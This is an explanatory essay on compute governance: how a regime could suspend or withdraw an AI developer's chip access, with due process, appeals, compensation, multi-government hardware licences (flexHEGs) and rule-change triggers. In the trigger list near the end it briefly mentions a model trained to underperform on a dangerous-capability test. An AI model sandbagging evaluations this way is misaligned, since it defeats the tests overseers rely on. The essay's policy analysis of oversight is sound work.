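Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would check how developers use their chips, and how those inspectors would keep the information secure. They expect some companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help opening a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid an outsider to break into the phone before the court hearing, so the court never decided whether the government could make Apple help. They also quote France's AI Commission, which thought Biden's order would reinforce "American dominance".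 These objections are mainly about monitoring, but a developer would have more reason to raise them if the same information could be used to withdraw its access to compute.

Cloud enforcement works poorly against a developer that owns its data centres or has a close partnership with its cloud provider. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have strong incentives to collude on false reports. The threat of a cutoff therefore falls mainly on developers that rent compute, including the mid-sized ones whose decision to join is most likely to depend on secure access.

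### A training run stopped halfway

Heim and colleagues call for formal rules on who can use compute at large scale, and for "a process for appeal and corrective action". They don't specify the details, but a hypothetical case illustrates most of the choices involved.

A developer rents 12,000 chips at €2 per chip-hour. It uses 10,000 of them for a 100-day, €48 million training run that it has declared to the regime. By day 50, it has spent €24 million on the run. That day, the provider's records suggest that the other 2,000 chips have been training a second large model for 25 days. The developer says they are training small test versions of the first model, which the rules allow.

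The rules should define a breach before a developer joins. A ban on "irresponsible development" would let the regime decide afterwards what the term covers. A ban on using more than a million chip-hours to train an undeclared model is much clearer. If a developer has run 2,000 chips for a total of 1.2 million chip-hours, for example, the only dispute is about what it was training.

Heim and colleagues think a provider can measure how much compute a customer uses, and can probably tell large-scale training from the use of a finished model. But the provider's records probably can't show which model the customer is training. Someone has to look at the code to find that out, and an independent inspector could do this without revealing the developer's secrets to the provider or a government.

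The provider shouldn't decide the case, because it may gain from ending the contract. If the market price has risen to €3 per chip-hour, the provider could earn an extra €288,000 a day by renting the chips to someone else.

The developer needs to be told which rule it may have broken and what the evidence is, and it needs a few days to reply. If it forgot to declare a second model, it could correct the mistake by declaring that model and submitting it for the same tests as the first. A chance to correct is less useful when nobody can undo the harm, for instance if the developer has already given a dangerous model to criminals.

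During the inspection, the regime could stop only the disputed job. The developer would then pay €96,000 a day for 2,000 idle chips, compared with €576,000 if the regime stopped all 12,000. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes hardware that can slow a chip by varying amounts. If the inspector confirms the breach, the penalty could start with a fine or a smaller allocation. The regime could keep full withdrawal for developers that lied or had breached the rules before.

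An appeal must be fast to be useful, because the run has only 50 days left and a court case could last for years. A standing panel of technical and legal experts could decide within ten days. It would need to be independent of both the provider and the officials who accused the developer.

If the panel sides with the developer, the regime should pay for the interruption. A ten-day stop would have cost €960,000 in idle chips if it halted only the disputed job, and €5.8 million if it halted everything. The developer should also get its lost days back on the same machines, since it may not find 10,000 connected chips anywhere else. A common fund would be a better source of compensation than the provider, which might hesitate to act on a real danger if it had to pay for every mistaken stop. The same fund could compensate a compliant developer that lost access because of an export ban.

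Some dangers require suspending access without first giving notice and waiting for a reply. If the model starts attacking computers outside the data centre, someone has to stop it at once, as with Anthropic's halt to outside cyber evaluations. An emergency suspension might last 72 hours and end automatically unless the panel renewed it. Stopping all 12,000 chips for that long would cost the developer €1.7 million. The developer would lose little training progress, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training, but the provider would have to keep the chips available. Permanent withdrawal could waste the whole €24 million unless the developer could move its half-trained model to another site.

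The rules should also limit the total length of emergency suspensions. Otherwise, officials could order ten in a row and keep the run idle for a month without proving anything.

### Rules that several governments must sign

A fair procedure offers less security if one government can rewrite it. One proposed solution is to build the rules into the chips and require several governments to approve any change. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call such devices flexHEGs in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

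In a flexHEG, an AI chip shares a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor that can read the data going in and out. The second processor can produce evidence about how the chip has been used without revealing the developer's secrets. It could also enforce rules directly, for example by halting a training run above a certain size unless the model passed a safety test. It accepts new rules only if the right parties have signed them cryptographically.

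Suppose seven governments share control and five must sign any new rule. No government could tighten the rules alone, and any three could block a change. This would protect a developer even if its own government, or the one that exported the chips, turned against it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a state able to make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing ordinary ones, but the other governments would have time to react.

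Cutting off a single developer works differently. The owner of a chip can block an incoming order to stop, so Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless someone renews it. They consider licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority or from all of them. For renewals, requiring more signatures makes access less secure. Suppose each of the seven governments has a 5% chance of refusing to renew a compliant developer's licence for political reasons, and they decide independently:

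| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that cut the developer off | Chance of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Seven | Almost zero |
| Four | Four | 0.02% |
| All seven | One | 30% |

In practice, allies might refuse renewal together, so the risk under majority rule would be higher than 0.02%. Letting any one government renew the licence gives the developer the most security, but the developer's home government could then protect it by renewing the licence even after a serious breach. A majority rule looks like the best compromise for renewals.

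The length of the licence matters too. A developer with a 30-day licence can't be sure of finishing a 100-day run, while one with a 100-day licence could finish the run even if the regime discovered a breach on the first day.

Fallback rules could limit what a developer loses when its licence expires. Petrie and colleagues compare these rules to a "bill of rights" that might let the chips keep doing small-scale work or running models that the authorities had already approved. But mistakes in the rules would be hard to fix, and an approved model might later turn out to be dangerous.

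Letting a state block updates creates another danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a state that discovers how to break the chips' protections and then refuses to sign the repair. Governments could prevent this by requiring fewer signatures for security repairs than for new restrictions. The design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows such differences, although governments would sometimes disagree about whether an update was only a repair.

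*International Security Applications* also discusses letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute, mainly so that lagging states could bargain with the leaders. This might help persuade lagging states to join, but a developer that had followed every rule could lose its compute because of a quarrel between governments.

### What does not work yet

The 2026 feasibility survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the cloud company's power to close accounts is the only one of these withdrawal methods that is ready to use. It finds that flexHEG verification and off-switches built into chips both need more research and development. It rates joint cryptographic approval of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

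Designers also have to decide what happens when a government doesn't respond to a request for its signature. In the invented case, the developer's licence might expire on day 80 because an official missed a deadline. Counting silence as consent would protect the developer, but a government with a safety concern would then have to object by the deadline.

Even a successful design would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would replace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer began work. The survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for widespread use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that much of the world's compute would remain outside any such system in the meantime. A developer with enough older chips could leave the regime and continue development.

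Changing the software built into existing chips would be quicker but less secure. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that a chip without the right protection accepts unauthorised software.

The hardware could also disable a compliant developer's chips by mistake. Some flexHEG designs would permanently disable a chip if they detected tampering, leaving no time for notice or an appeal. If one chip in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, the developer with 12,000 chips would lose about three during its 100-day run. It could probably cope with that, but a faulty rule that stopped all its chips at once would be far more serious. Petrie and Aarne make it a design goal to keep false alarms rare, but only large-scale use could confirm that a design meets this goal.

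Another design described in the survey would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the last 50 days of the run would take more than 13 years, so in practice this would be little milder than an off-switch.

Governments may reject remote off-switches even if engineers solve these problems. According to the survey, states that import chips are likely to resist giving a few chip-producing countries this much control, and even the IAEA can't remotely shut down a nuclear plant. Bernabei and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the main obstacle to new compute rules was political, not technological. That is a fair description of cloud cutoffs, but it was too optimistic about hardware, which still has technical problems to solve.

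### How freely the rules should change

Petrie and colleagues want the rules to be easy to update so that governments can respond to new dangers without negotiating another treaty. They suggest, for example, that chips might have to install an update every three months, or more often if the situation became more dangerous.

Fixed limits can go out of date. According to the survey, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a limit 16 times higher than today's largest run would affect ordinary frontier models within two years. Better training methods cause the opposite problem by letting a developer build an equally dangerous model with less compute and stay below the limit.

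If a regime can change its promises at short notice, participants will trust them less, as buyers of American chips now have reason to do. A developer might still join but avoid long training runs.

The original plan for flexHEGs included permanent limits on future rules. One such limit would have prevented governments from ever adding a rule that forced chips to report their owners' activities. Petrie and colleagues think permanent limits are probably infeasible in early versions, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one. They also doubt that those who control the rules would agree to limit their own power.

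A regime can give participants stronger rights without weakening its safety rules. Fisheries regulators set more cautious catch limits where fishers had stronger rights, although this may be partly because the fishers wanted cautious limits.

A regime can protect short-lived investments from new rules more fully than long-lived ones. If new rules apply only to training runs that start after the announcement, a developer halfway through a 100-day run can finish it, and the rule reaches that developer 50 days late. Protecting a data centre in the same way could delay a safety rule for five years or more. It would then be better to apply the rule at once and compensate the owner for equipment it could no longer use.

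Regimes can also announce many changes in advance as triggers, so that developers know what will lead to stricter rules:

- Compute. A run that passes a stated size would need an outside test before it could continue. The provider can measure this, and the regime could revise the number on a fixed date each year.
- Test results. A model that could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help would have to move to a more secure site. This is closer to the actual danger, but a developer might train its model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing that a very difficult open problem.
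- Security failures. If someone stole a model, the developer would have to pass an inspection before training a more powerful one.
- Experience. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests starting with a narrow set of rules and expanding it through a multilateral process as trust grows. A regime could publish the order in which it planned to add them.

The rules cannot list every danger that would justify suspending access, because some are unforeseen, but they can specify who may declare an emergency, how long a suspension can last and who pays if the suspension turns out to be a mistake. A developer can budget for a 72-hour suspension that costs €1.7 million, for example, but not for one that might last indefinitely.
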